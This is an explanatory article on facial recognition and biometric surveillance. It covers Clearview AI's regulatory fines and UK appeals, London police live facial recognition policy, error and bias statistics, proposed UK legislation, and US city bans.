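# Facial recognition and biometric surveillance in democracies

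## How facial recognition works and why regulators fined Clearview AI

Facial recognition software uses an image of a face to identify a person or to check that someone is who they claim to be. Phones unlock this way, and border gates compare travellers with their passport photographs. Police forces also use it to identify strangers, and this use has met the most resistance in democracies. Regulators in Europe and Britain have fined Clearview AI, which sells the technology, and a number of American cities have banned their own departments from using it. Rules govern how London's police use it with street cameras, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 limits its use.

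Clearview AI, a New York firm that started in 2017, copies photographs of faces from the public internet and sells police forces a tool for searching them. Since 2022, five European data protection authorities, the national regulators that enforce privacy law, have fined it.

### From a face to a name

Facial recognition software finds the face in a picture and computes from it a list of numbers called a face template, also known as an embedding or vector. Developers train the software on many photographs until it produces similar templates for pictures of the same person and dissimilar templates for pictures of different people. To compare two faces, the software computes a similarity score for their templates. The operator sets a match threshold, the score above which the software reports a possible match.

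No threshold prevents all errors. Poor light or ten years of ageing will lower the similarity score for two pictures of the same person, while pictures of siblings can score high. Raising the threshold reduces false matches between strangers but makes the software miss more people it should find.

False matches become a bigger problem as the database grows. Unlocking a phone takes a single comparison, but a one-to-many search, which identifies a person by comparing one face with a whole database, takes one comparison for every stored template. If the software wrongly pairs two strangers once in every million comparisons, searching 10,000 templates will produce one false match in about a hundred searches, and searching 60 billion will produce about 60,000 false matches each time. The operator of a database that large has to set the threshold much higher and accept more misses, or give the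 user a ranked list of candidates to check.

Police run such searches in two ways. In live facial recognition (LFR), cameras scan passers-by and software immediately compares their faces with a watchlist of people the police want to find. In retrospective facial recognition, which Clearview sells, an investigator compares a face from a stored photograph or recording with a database after the event.

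Open societies have long relied, mostly without noticing, on the difficulty of identifying people. Police could follow one demonstrator home but hardly ten thousand. If software can name everyone in a photograph of a march with almost no effort, that protection disappears, and people who expect to be named may avoid marches, clinics or meetings with journalists. People also can't change their faces as they would a leaked password. Critics also fear function creep, the spread of a surveillance tool beyond the purpose that justified it. For example, a database used to find murderers could also be used to find hecklers.

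Supporters point to the cases that face search solves. In Germany, journalists used a tool similar to Clearview's, which led to the successful end of a decades-long search for a domestic terrorist. The Library of Congress' *Netherlands* (2024) reports that the governing parties then proposed letting the federal police use such databases, and that legal scholars objected that the plan would breach both the German constitution and EU law. The case is good evidence that the searches work, but it is also a little uncomfortable because a stalker could use the same kind of tool to find a former partner.

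### A photograph's path through Clearview

Suppose a woman in Rotterdam puts a holiday picture on a public profile. One of Clearview's crawlers, programs that visit web pages automatically, copies the picture, a process known as scraping. According to the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025), a British appeal ruling, the company's algorithms then map the face, assign it vectors and store the image with additional data in a searchable collection of tens of billions of images.

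Months later, a detective in another country uploads a "probe image", perhaps a still from a shop's camera. The system computes a template for it, runs a one-to-many search and returns the stored pictures that resemble it most, along with data such as a link to the page each came from. A high similarity score shows only that two faces look alike. The name usually comes from the page, so the link matters to the product about as much as the template does. The woman in Rotterdam may never have heard of Clearview, and a friend could have posted the picture.

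BuzzFeed News reported early on that the database held more than 3 billion images from sites such as Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn. The Dutch authority counted more than 30 billion in its 2024 decision, and by then the sources included news sites, police mugshots and American public databases of convicted people. A later Czech article, Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří*, gives 60 billion faces in its headline. A large database does not guarantee a match. A man named Williams told BuzzFeed News that he had tried the software on two people he knew and got no matches. When a search finds nothing, the software may have missed the face or the database may never have held it, and the user cannot tell which.

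In September 2026, Clearview was reported to be testing a prototype AI assistant called InquiryIQ. Gulf News' *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*, which relays a report by the magazine *WIRED*, says the assistant takes the result of a face search and looks online for the person's aliases, employers, addresses, social-media accounts and associates. Clearview calls the tool an "analyst assistant" and says that it has not released it to police, that a human would have to verify the output, and that automation could leave a clearer record of how an investigator found something. A clearer record would be a real benefit. But if the initial match is false, the investigator would receive a detailed and largely accurate biography of the wrong person, and that detail may well make the investigator less likely to doubt the match.

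### What the regulators found

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018, and Britain kept it after Brexit as the UK GDPR. Anyone who processes personal data, even just by collecting or storing it, needs one of a short list of legal bases, of which consent is the best known. In 2021 the London campaign group Privacy International and others complained about Clearview in five jurisdictions. The group writes in *Clearview and the long arm of the law* that regulators in all five found the company's conduct illegal.

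The Dutch decision of 16 May 2024 led to the largest of the fines. Clearview did not have consent from the people in its database, so the remaining legal basis was "legitimate interest", which lets a company use data without consent unless people's rights outweigh the company's interests. The Dutch authority held that Clearview's business interest did not qualify. According to the Library of Congress's summary of the reasoning, large-scale processing of personal data is central to Clearview's service.

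Clearview's use of the templates breached a stricter rule, Article 9 of the GDPR, which gives special protection to biometric data that identifies a person, along with data on health and religion, and prohibits its use unless one of a few exceptions applies. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, lists the remaining violations in *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*. The company did not adequately inform people that it held their data, left two requests for access unanswered, did nothing to help Dutch residents exercise their right of access, and appointed no representative in the EU. The right of access depends on the duty to inform, because people who don't know they are in a database will not ask to see their data or have it deleted.

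The Dutch authority considered the case more serious because Clearview's database included minors and because the company had carried on knowing that other European authorities had already punished it for the same thing.

| Country | Date of decision | Fine | Further penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20m | |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5m | |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20m | |
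| France | October 2022 | €20m | €5.2m, April 2023 |
| Netherlands | May 2024 | €30.5m | up to €5.1m if violations continue |

Regulators repeatedly fined Clearview €20m because that is the GDPR's maximum for a company of its size. For the most serious violations, the GDPR allows a fine of 4 percent of worldwide annual sales or €20m, whichever is greater, as Techzine's *France fines Clearview the maximum amount allowed for GDPR violations* explains. The Dutch figure is higher because it is a total for several violations.

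### What Clearview has paid and deleted

The French data protection authority, the CNIL, summoned Clearview to a hearing. The company signed for the letter but sent no one to represent it, according to the CNIL's *Deliberation of the Restricted Committee No. SAN-2022-019* (2022). Along with a €20m fine, the CNIL ordered Clearview to stop collecting data on people in France without a legal basis and to delete what it had. Clearview had two months to comply before it would owe €100,000 a day, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview denies jurisdiction of French regulator in response to €20M fine*. The CNIL received no proof of compliance, according to the EDPB's *Facial recognition*, and in April 2023 it added a penalty of €5.2m, equal to 52 days at the daily rate.

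That penalty seems to have had no more effect than the fine. The Dutch trade magazine Computable reported in *AP toont tanden in acties tegen Uber en Clearview* (September 2024) that the French and Greek authorities had been unable to make Clearview pay. The company called the Dutch decision unenforceable and did not file an objection, so under Dutch law it also lost the right to appeal. Privacy International, which opposes the company, says Clearview has "rejected, ignored or evaded" the fines, and there is no sign that it has paid any of them. The euro fines and the French penalty total €95.7m.

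There is just as little sign that Clearview has deleted Europeans' data. The Dutch authority found the violations still going on in 2024, and the database has apparently doubled since. The obstacle is more practical than legal, because Clearview has no European office with a bank account to freeze, and American courts do not usually collect fines for foreign governments. The decisions probably keep Clearview from selling in the EU, since a European police force could hardly buy a service that its own regulator has declared illegal. But they have not removed European faces from the searches that Clearview sells elsewhere, including to American federal agencies. In Illinois, where residents sued the company themselves, Clearview agreed to a settlement, but a federal appeals court has since vacated it, as reported in Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*.

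### Clearview's defence and the British case

Clearview has long argued that, like a web search engine, it gathers only publicly viewable photographs. After the Dutch fine, it added that it has no place of business or customers in the Netherlands or the EU and does nothing else that would bring it under the GDPR, according to Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog* (2024). It also says it serves only intelligence and investigation services outside the EU. To the last claim, Aleid Wolfsen, who chairs the Dutch authority, replied, "That's bad enough," as quoted in Fortune (2024).

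The GDPR contains no general exemption for public information, which weakens the argument that Clearview could use photographs because they were public. Article 9 has an exception for data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves, but a woman who posts a holiday picture has published only the picture, not a template of her face. If a friend posted it, she has not published even the picture. The comparison with a search engine also fails, because Clearview's customers use a face to find a name, whereas an ordinary text search needs a name to start from.

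Two more serious points are that Clearview has no European customers and that its clients are foreign police. Whether they help Clearview depends on the scope of the GDPR. Article 3 covers a company outside the EU if its processing is "related to" monitoring the behaviour of people in the EU, wherever its customers are. Article 2 excludes some activities, including those outside the scope of EU law. Clearview chose to contest these clauses in Britain. Clifford Chance's *The reach of GDPR and the breadth of behavioural monitoring* (2025) notes that a British court has to consider both the EU and UK versions of the GDPR, because Clearview's processing began before Brexit took full effect and continued afterwards.

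The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined Clearview £7,552,800 in May 2022 and issued an enforcement notice. Clearview appealed to the First-tier Tribunal, which considered jurisdiction first and ruled for the company on 17 October 2023. According to 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*, the tribunal found that Clearview's activities fell within the territorial reach of Article 3, but that Article 2 took them outside the law's subject matter. The tribunal therefore concluded that the ICO had no power to issue the fine or the enforcement notice.

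On 6 October 2025 three judges of the Upper Tribunal reversed that result. They rejected Clearview's argument that its work was so bound up with the functions of its state clients that regulating it would amount to regulating foreign governments. In a passage that Privacy International quotes, they found Clearview and its clients no more "merged" than the parties to any other transaction that transfers electronic data. They read the Article 2 exclusion narrowly, as covering only activities that EU member states have kept under their own control. The ICO had argued for a wider reading, and the judges' rejection of it may be why the ICO won on only three of its four grounds.

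The Upper Tribunal agreed with the lower tribunal's result on Article 3 and gave broader reasons. Clearview had claimed that it amasses data passively, with nobody watching, but the judges held that monitoring does not require a human watcher. Automatically collecting, sorting and storing data can count as monitoring if the purpose is the possible later use of profiling techniques, even by someone else. The judges also held that Article 3 covers a company whose processing is related to monitoring by another party, such as a police client. This seems the better reading of a law written for automated systems, because requiring a human watcher would let companies escape the rule by automating more. The reading is also broad, and could cover many firms that store data about Europeans for others to search.

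The ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) welcomed the outcome, and a later note on the same page records that on 19 December 2025 Clearview received permission to go to the Court of Appeal. The court heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out the three grounds of appeal as Privacy International describes them. The group has joined the case on the ICO's side, so this is an opponent's account of Clearview's position:

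- Ground 1: Clearview does not itself monitor the behaviour of people in the UK.
- Ground 2: its processing is not "related to" monitoring by its clients.
- Ground 3: even if it is, the processing escapes the UK GDPR because it forms part of a service to foreign states.

If the court finds that Clearview itself monitors people, the company loses regardless of the other grounds, since by Privacy International's account it does not claim a state's immunity for its own activities. If the court finds that Clearview does not monitor people and that its processing is unrelated to its clients' monitoring, the company is outside Article 3 and wins. Ground 3 decides the case only if the clients do the monitoring and Clearview's processing relates to it. Privacy International warns that exempting Clearview in that case would leave a gap in the law, because the company would be exempt for serving a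 state and the state could avoid scrutiny by relying on a private company.

The enforcement notice may matter more to Clearview than the fine. In *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, Burt (2026) reports the company's argument that an order to delete data could end its business. This is plausible because scraped photographs carry no label showing where their subjects live, so Clearview may be unable to delete only the British faces. No judgment appears to have come out by early December 2026. More than four years after the fine, the British courts have considered only whether the ICO was entitled to impose it. If the ICO wins, the case would go back to the First-tier Tribunal, which has yet to consider whether Clearview broke the law.

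### Attempts to reach the managers

Because fines against Clearview are hard to enforce, some of its opponents have turned to the people who run it. When the Dutch authority announced its fine in September 2024, Wolfsen said it would investigate whether it could hold the company's leadership personally liable and fine them. Computable named Hoan Ton-That, then the chief executive, and his fellow directors, and reported that the authority was considering this step in case it could not collect the fines. The theory is that directors are liable for a violation if they know of it, can stop it and let it continue. The finding that Clearview knowingly carried on after earlier sanctions would help show that they knew. A fine on an individual in America would still be as hard to collect as a fine on the company, unless that person had money in Europe.

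A criminal case would be more serious. The GDPR lets member states add their own penalties, and Austria has made some deliberate misuse of personal data a crime. In October 2025 noyb, a Vienna privacy organisation led by the lawyer Max Schrems, filed a criminal complaint there against Clearview and its managers. The complaint only asks prosecutors to act, but if they brought charges, a manager could risk arrest on a trip to Europe. Unpaid fines have not created that risk so far. Neither the Dutch inquiry nor the Austrian complaint appears to have produced a public result.

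## Live facial recognition by London's police

The Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main force, has used live facial recognition since 2016 and made it a routine tool in January 2020. Unlike Clearview's customers, who can search for anyone, the Met looks only for people on a watchlist, now about 18,000 names long, but the software has to scan everyone who walks past to find them. Parliament has never passed a law specifically about live facial recognition. The limits on its use come from general privacy and data protection law, two court cases and the Met's own policy.

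### An afternoon's scanning in Wood Green

On 18 March 2026 the Metropolitan Police ran live facial recognition cameras on the High Road in Wood Green, north London, for five and a quarter hours, according to the force's log, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026). The High Court judgment *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026) describes how such a deployment works.

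An officer who wants to use the cameras applies in writing to an authorising officer, who must consider whether the deployment is likely to work, whether a less intrusive method would do, and whether the benefit justifies scanning so many people. Staff build the watchlist from existing photographs, no more than 24 hours before the deployment according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. The Wood Green watchlist contained 17,338 people. The force normally announces deployments online and puts up signs at the site.

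The software checks each face that enters the cameras' range against the whole list, and the match threshold is currently 0.64. If there is no alert, the system immediately deletes the template, and the operator watching the video sees that face only as a blur. The police can keep the footage for up to 31 days.

After an alert, trained officers compare the two pictures and decide whether the match is plausible. They usually speak to the person, but under the policy an alert alone does not justify an arrest, a search or detention. In Wood Green the cameras scanned about 31,000 faces and the software raised 22 alerts. Officers confirmed 19 as correct and two as false, and logged the remaining one as true but unconfirmed. They made ten arrests and took no action on eleven of the alerts.

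### Bridges and the "who" and "where" questions

The first big court case on live facial recognition came from Wales. Ed Bridges sued South Wales Police under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which lets the state interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law". Judges take this to require published rules clear enough to stop officials acting arbitrarily, a standard known as foreseeability. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that the Welsh rules gave officers too much discretion over who could be on a watchlist and where the cameras could go. One watchlist category was "other persons where intelligence is required", and no document set criteria for location. The human rights group Liberty, which acted for Bridges, notes that the court also found breaches of data protection law.

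Bridges lost on the separate question of proportionality, which is whether the benefit justifies the intrusion. The judges thought the effect on a passer-by negligible if the system scans a face and deletes the data straight away, and they held that the number of people scanned did not give that effect more weight. Critics of LFR object above all to its scale, so they lost more from this part of the ruling than they gained from the rest.

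### Shaun Thompson's stop

On 23 February 2024 the cameras near London Bridge station flagged Shaun Thompson, a Black Londoner who volunteers with a group that tries to prevent youth violence. The software had matched him with his brother, who had allegedly breached bail after being accused of causing Thompson grievous bodily harm. Officers doubted the match but still questioned Thompson and made him prove who he was. When he declined to give fingerprints, they threatened him with arrest. They ended the stop after checking police records on the brother, and a passport photograph on Thompson's phone confirmed his identity. The stop lasted 30 minutes, according to the South East Londoner, a local news site.

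It is understandable that the software mistook one brother for the other. The officers' conduct is harder to excuse, because human judgment is the safeguard against such errors, and Thompson had to clear himself even though the officers had doubts.

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, sued in May 2024. The Met had already decided to review its rules, and it replaced them on 11 September 2024. It later agreed to pay Thompson a settlement. The case continued only as a challenge to the new policy, so the court never ruled on whether the stop was lawful.

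### The 2024 policy in court

The new policy permits LFR for three purposes.

| Purpose | Where the cameras may go | Who may be on the watchlist |
|---|---|---|
| Hotspots for crime or missing persons | In the hotspot or on access routes within about 300 metres | Suspects in the hotspot's main types of offence, suspects in serious crimes, people wanted by the courts, people under certain court orders, offenders under public-protection supervision; in missing-person hotspots, all missing people the Met seeks |
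| Protecting infrastructure, or public events under threat | Within about 300 metres of the site, or near its transport links | Largely similar groups, plus people with terrorism convictions and people banned from the area |
| Specific intelligence | Where intelligence suggests a sought person will be | Suspects in serious crimes, people wanted by the courts, supervised offenders, missing or vulnerable people, some victims of serious crime |

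Crime hotspots accounted for 229 of the 240 deployments in the log from January to August 2026. To find them, the Met divided London into a fixed grid of hexagons, each 400 metres from corner to corner. Analysts score each hexagon on the number of crimes over three years, the harm those crimes did and the number of days on which they happened, then adjust for the neighbouring hexagons. Under the policy, a small area is a hotspot if its crime rate, or the rate at which crime is rising there, is in the top quarter for the local policing area, so even the safest policing area in London has hotspots.

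The claimants argued that this let officers choose almost any busy place. Their expert, Martin Utley, a professor of operational research, first estimated that hotspots and their access routes covered 85% of London, then 62% when he counted only roads. The Met put hotspots at 25% of London, or 7.6% counting only the parts where a camera could stand.

On 21 April 2026 Holgate and Farbey upheld the policy and refused to admit Utley's reports. They reasoned that the size of the area a rule covers does not show whether the rule is clear, so the percentages did not help. They held that the policy kept officers from acting arbitrarily because it set conditions on why and where they could use the technology and whom they could look for, and required them to assess proportionality each time.

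The court ruled on foreseeability and did not decide whether the scanning was proportionate. The claimants had not argued that it was excessive, probably because of what the Court of Appeal had said in Bridges, and the judges stressed that they were not assessing the merits of LFR. A rule to scan everyone everywhere might also pass the foreseeability test, since it would leave no room for arbitrary decisions. It would still have to survive a separate challenge on proportionality, which the Met's policy has not yet faced. As of early December 2026, there is no sign that an appeal has changed the result.

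The judges also left open how carefully the Met tailors its watchlists. They noticed that some lists from 2023 and 2024 were exactly the same size, which was hard to explain as coincidence, but the claimants had not pleaded the point. The Met calls each list "bespoke", but its log for 3 June 2026 records a list of 17,348 people for Forest Gate, in east London, and another of the same size for Marble Arch, in the West End. If the two lists were the same, that would cast doubt on the Met's description.

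### Two ways to count a false alert

The Met's most recent annual report on live facial recognition (LFR) covers September 2024 to September 2025. The force says its deployments led to 962 arrests (Metropolitan Police, *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer*, 2025). *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025) reports 203 deployments and 2,077 alerts. Ten of the alerts were false. The cameras scanned more than 3 million faces, so about one face in 300,000 set off a false alert, or 0.0003%, the figure the Met prefers. As a share of alerts, the ten errors come to about one in 208, or 0.5%.

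| Period | Match threshold | False alerts per face | False alerts per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to 10 September 2024 | 0.60, rising to 0.64 in July | 1 in 33,435 | 1 in 48 |
| September 2024 to September 2025 | 0.64 | about 1 in 300,000 | 1 in 208 |
| January to August 2026 | 0.64 | about 1 in 308,000 | 1 in 182 |

The two rates differ so much because almost nobody who walks past the cameras is on the watchlist. Dividing false alerts by all those faces gives a passer-by's tiny risk of a false alert on one walk past. An officer who has just received an alert needs to know how often alerts are wrong, which is roughly once in 200. This second rate also depends on how many wanted people walk past. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that British Transport Police, which polices the railways, spent £320,000 on a London trial that scanned more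 than 500,000 faces. The trial produced one false match, a better rate per face than the Met's, and no arrests directly from facial recognition.

False matches per face scanned fell about ninefold after the Met raised the match threshold in July 2024, and the higher threshold is the most likely reason. The log doesn't show how many more matches the system missed as a result, because nobody can count the wanted people whom the cameras failed to recognise.

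### Bias in the laboratory and on the street

In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested the Met's software on footage from real deployments. At a threshold of 0.6, the software wrongly matched one face in 6,000 against a watchlist of 10,000 people, and one in 60,000 against a list of 1,000. Lindsey Chiswick, the Met's lead on facial recognition, told the High Court that the NPL had found no statistically significant differences by race or gender, and the claimants did not dispute this. The result is reassuring, but the test could have missed a real difference because errors this rare leave few cases to compare.

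Eight of the ten people behind the false alerts from street use in the annual report were Black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The Met pointed to the small sample size, but even ten cases provide some evidence. The London Assembly's *New report Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause*, which sets out research by an Assembly member, lists areas where the Met used LFR in 2024. Among these examples, Thornton Heath has the highest proportion of Black residents, at 40%. Even if 40% of everyone scanned in London had been Black, eight or more of the ten people would be Black by chance only about 1.2% of the time.

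False alerts could be more common for Black people even if the software is not biased. If Black people are over-represented on the watchlist, software that treats every pair of faces alike will still compare a Black passer-by with more people who look similar, and so produce more false alerts. The effect on the person the police stop is the same either way. The 2026 log does not record ethnicity, so outsiders cannot yet check whether the pattern has continued.

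Garbett's broader finding, that more than half of the 2024 deployments were in areas with above-average Black populations, is weaker evidence of bias, because cameras placed at random would also often be in such areas. The High Court heard only a thin argument on discrimination and did not accept it.

### What the arrests show

The police case for LFR rests mainly on arrests. More than a quarter of the 962 arrests involved violence against women and girls, and by October 2025 more than 1,000 people had been charged or cautioned after an LFR arrest. The Met logged about 1,230 more arrests from January to August 2026. These numbers are substantial, but nobody knows how many of the suspects officers would have found anyway. The public seems to support police use of facial recognition. In a 2025 Home Office survey cited by POST, Parliament's research office, 64% supported it and 11% opposed it.

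The Met makes larger claims for its cameras in Croydon, south London, which it mounted on street furniture instead of vans. The force's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots* gives the results of 24 operations there between October 2025 and March 2026. More than 470,000 people walked past the cameras, one of them set off a false alert, and officers made 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 people scanned.

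The Met also reported that crime in the area fell by 10.5%, which Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* describes as a comparison with the same period a year earlier. Neither that account nor the government's mentions a comparison area, so the fall could reflect a wider trend. The Met had also used LFR heavily in Croydon before the pilot, which makes the earlier year a poor baseline. At the reported rate of one arrest every 35 minutes, 173 arrests imply about 100 hours of scanning in six months, or little more than 2% of the time. Cameras used so little seem unlikely to have cut crime by a tenth.

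Big Brother Watch (2025) raises a different objection, that most of the people the system flagged were not wanted for arrest. The annual report's totals are consistent with this, since fewer than half of the alerts led to an arrest. Many of the other alerts were for people under court orders or supervision. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, for example, police used LFR to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them. Whether the other 79 stops were useful or needlessly intrusive depends on what a watchlist is for.

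### Protest and the spread of the cameras

LFR may deter people from attending lawful gatherings, which is known as the chilling effect. Carlo told the High Court that she had decided not to join a republican demonstration at the King's Coronation after the Met announced that it would use LFR there, and that she avoids the Notting Hill Carnival for the same reason. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, a public watchdog that intervened in the case, wants police to meet a higher standard of justification for using LFR at protests. The Met acknowledges the risk in its policy, which requires officers to weigh it.

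Carlo's evidence shows the effect in at least one committed campaigner. It is hard to measure how many others feel the same, because people who stay at home don't appear in any records. The question became more pressing in May 2026, when the Met first used LFR at a protest, the "Unite the Kingdom" march, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* (2026). The log entry that appears to match, for King's Cross on 16 May, shows about 13,000 faces, three alerts and three arrests.

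Critics can cite the technology's history as evidence of function creep. In the Bridges case, the claimant's lawyers wanted to restrict watchlists to "serious criminals at large". The Met's list of hotspot offences now includes theft, drugs and immigration offences. Its cameras have moved from vans to Croydon's lampposts, and the force planned to have them in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). Mark Rowley, the Met's commissioner, also wants to use AI to analyse ordinary CCTV footage. He argues in Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) that policing will fail if it cannot keep up with criminals' use of technology.

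A trial of handheld facial recognition with 100 officers followed in November 2026. The Met distinguishes this from LFR because an officer chooses whom to photograph instead of scanning everyone who passes. This avoids scanning bystanders but gives more weight to one officer's choice. The April ruling covered only the policy on live cameras, and the judges declined to consider whether the Met might one day connect LFR to the city's CCTV network, calling that speculation. That is a fair position for a court, but it means each expansion can be well under way before anyone can challenge it.

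### The government's proposed law

The government consulted on new rules from December 2025 to February 2026 and published its plans on 4 November. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) describes the existing law as a patchwork and proposes a statute, an independent watchdog and a legally binding code of practice. In extreme cases, the watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a force that broke the rules from using the technology. Police would have to use software that has passed independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. Businesses such as shops would get a separate code. The statute would cover other public bodies as well as the police, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026).

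The injunction would be a real change, since the Met's policy now relies mostly on the force's own chain of command. The proposed limit on deployments looks weaker. Police could use facial recognition only when officers believe that wanted people "could be present in an area", but with 18,000 people on the watchlist, almost any London high street would meet that test. Bridges's lawyers had asked for reasonable suspicion or a real probability. The announcement also doesn't mention approval by a judge, which EU law generally requires for live use, with exceptions. The government is spending £11 million to triple the number of LFR vans available to forces in England and Wales.

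William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversees police use of biometrics and public cameras, replied on 17 November in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). He welcomed the plans but asked how the law would define necessity and proportionality, which safeguards would be in the statute and which only in the code, and whether the watchdog would have enough money and staff. He expects facial recognition to spread into existing camera networks, officers' body cameras and drones, and wants Parliament to be able to add new technologies to the law.

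The government intends to put the new rules in a Police Reform Bill, which it had not yet introduced when Webster wrote. The Home Office has said new laws would take about two years to pass, according to Computer Weekly. In the meantime, the Met can still rewrite its own policy.

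## City bans and state law in the United States

Like Britain's Parliament, the US Congress has never passed a law specifically about police use of facial recognition. Some American cities responded by banning their own departments from using it, starting with San Francisco in 2019. Illinois already had a law that lets residents sue companies that take their biometric data without consent.

### Three ordinances

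San Francisco's original ordinance (San Francisco Board of Supervisors, *Administrative Code*, 2019) barred any city department from obtaining, keeping, accessing or using facial recognition or information derived from it. It binds the police but not private businesses. The code as later amended (City and County of San Francisco, 2019) exempts federally regulated facilities at the airport and port. The district attorney and the sheriff can also use a surveillance tool if they certify in writing that they need it for an investigation or prosecution. The police may receive a match they did not request, as long as they log it.

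The first version of San Francisco's ban covered even city phones that unlock with a face. In December 2019 the Board of Supervisors let departments keep such devices if they leave the function unused. The new wording also narrowed the ban to facial recognition on "City-issued" software and devices. Read literally, this wording would not cover a search that another police force runs on its own software. But the exception for matches that officers did not request would make little sense if they were free to request them, so it is at least arguable that the ban covers requested searches too. Before suing, a resident must give the city 30 days to correct the violation.

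Boston's 2020 ordinance is clearer about when police may use evidence from a face search. They may use it to investigate a specific crime only if no Boston official produced or requested it (Boston City Council, *Report of Committee Chair*, 2020). The ban also covers contractors and vendors. Anyone can sue over a violation, and the city pays the legal costs of those who win. The ordinance keeps unlawful matches out of the city's own proceedings, but does not by itself keep them out of criminal court. It also does not stop companies or federal agencies such as the FBI from using the technology in Boston (Jarmanning, 2020).

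Portland, Oregon, went further in 2020 by passing one ordinance for city departments and another for businesses. The second, the City of Portland's *Chapter 34.10 Prohibit the use of Face Recognition Technologies by Private Entities*, covers places open to the public, such as shops, restaurants and hotels. It does not apply to private homes or clubs, and people can still unlock their own phones with their faces. Anyone injured by a material violation can claim the greater of their losses or $1,000 for each day it lasted, which gives businesses a stronger reason to comply than an order to stop would.

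### Arguments over the bans

Supporters of the bans made two arguments. The first is that the technology makes too many mistakes, particularly with darker-skinned people and women. Portland's mayor, Ted Wheeler, said the bans were necessary "until we see more responsible development", according to the City of Portland. Better software weakens this argument but strengthens the second, which is that facial recognition would make surveillance too effective. Brian Hofer, who chaired a privacy commission in neighbouring Oakland, told Fortune (2019) that his biggest concern was that facial recognition would "get too good and be the perfect form of surveillance". San Francisco's supervisors wrote in the ordinance that the technology would threaten people's ability to live free of continuous government monitoring.

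Opponents of bans argued that they also give up the technology's benefits. Daniel Castro, of a technology think tank, told the Las Vegas Review-Journal that San Francisco would be "frozen in time with outdated technology", and that comparisons with China ignored America's constitutional protections. Police point to results. Searches by New York's police led to nearly 3,000 arrests in five and a half years, about ten a week, according to a 2019 Georgetown University report cited by the ABA Journal. As in London, police might have found some of those suspects without the technology. An Oregon sheriff's sergeant whose office used it told the ABA Journal that it was not "the be-all-end-all".

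### Searches by other agencies

At first the bans changed little for some police forces. San Francisco police had stopped testing facial recognition in 2017, and Boston police told the city council that they did not use it because it was unreliable. The Markup examined 17 bans in *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021) and reported that police still saw ways to use the technology.

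Some police got around city bans by asking other agencies to run searches. In 2024 The Washington Post found from police documents that officers in San Francisco and Austin, Texas, had repeatedly asked neighbouring forces to search for suspects' faces. After the ban, San Francisco's police made at least five such requests to a regional intelligence centre and the police of nearby Daly City, none of which produced a match. Austin's police made 13, according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others to do it for them*. Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's former district attorney, said, "Police are using it but not saying they are using it."

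Five known requests in about five years is very few for a city of San Francisco's size, so the ban probably prevented most searches. But the count includes only requests that left a record, and officers who think a request could get them in trouble have a reason to avoid leaving one.

Some states have since loosened their limits. Virginia replaced a near-total ban on local police use with a set of rules in 2022, and California let a three-year ban on facial recognition in police body cameras expire at the end of that year. New York City may be adding restrictions. *Fearing Threat to Immigrants, Advocates Push for New Regulations on Facial Recognition* (Guerrero, 2026) describes bills to restrict face and voice scans at businesses and in residential buildings.

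### New Orleans and its private cameras

New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020, a month after the local news site The Lens revealed that police had been using it despite years of denials. The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing and other surveillance tech* reports that the measure was less ambitious than the original proposal. Unlike San Francisco's ban, it took away a tool that police were using.

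New Orleans's ban on facial recognition lasted less than two years. In July 2022, during a surge in violent crime, the city council voted 4–2 to let police request face searches when investigating violent crimes, according to Police Magazine (2022). The change covered 39 offences, according to Insurance Journal's *New Orleans Mayor OKs Facial Recognition Use for Cops* (2022). The ACLU of Louisiana, a civil liberties group, objected in *ACLU Louisiana issues statement after New Orleans City Council reverses surveillance* that even the sponsors had admitted having no evidence that the change would reduce violence.

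The council had also planned to require a judge's approval for each request. Criminal court judges objected that they did not understand the technology well enough, and the council dropped the requirement (The Lens, *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition*, 2022). The rules still prohibited using facial recognition as a "surveillance tool".

Project NOLA, a nonprofit run by former police officer Bryan Lagarde, added live facial recognition to its private camera network that same year. According to WWNO's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025), about 200 of its more than 5,000 cameras scan for some 250 people on "hot lists". Some are wanted by the authorities, and Lagarde adds others himself because they appear to be involved in serious crime. On busy days the system produces hundreds of hits. Because the list is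 so short, either the cameras keep finding the same people or many of the hits are wrong. Project NOLA appears to have published no error figures that would show which.

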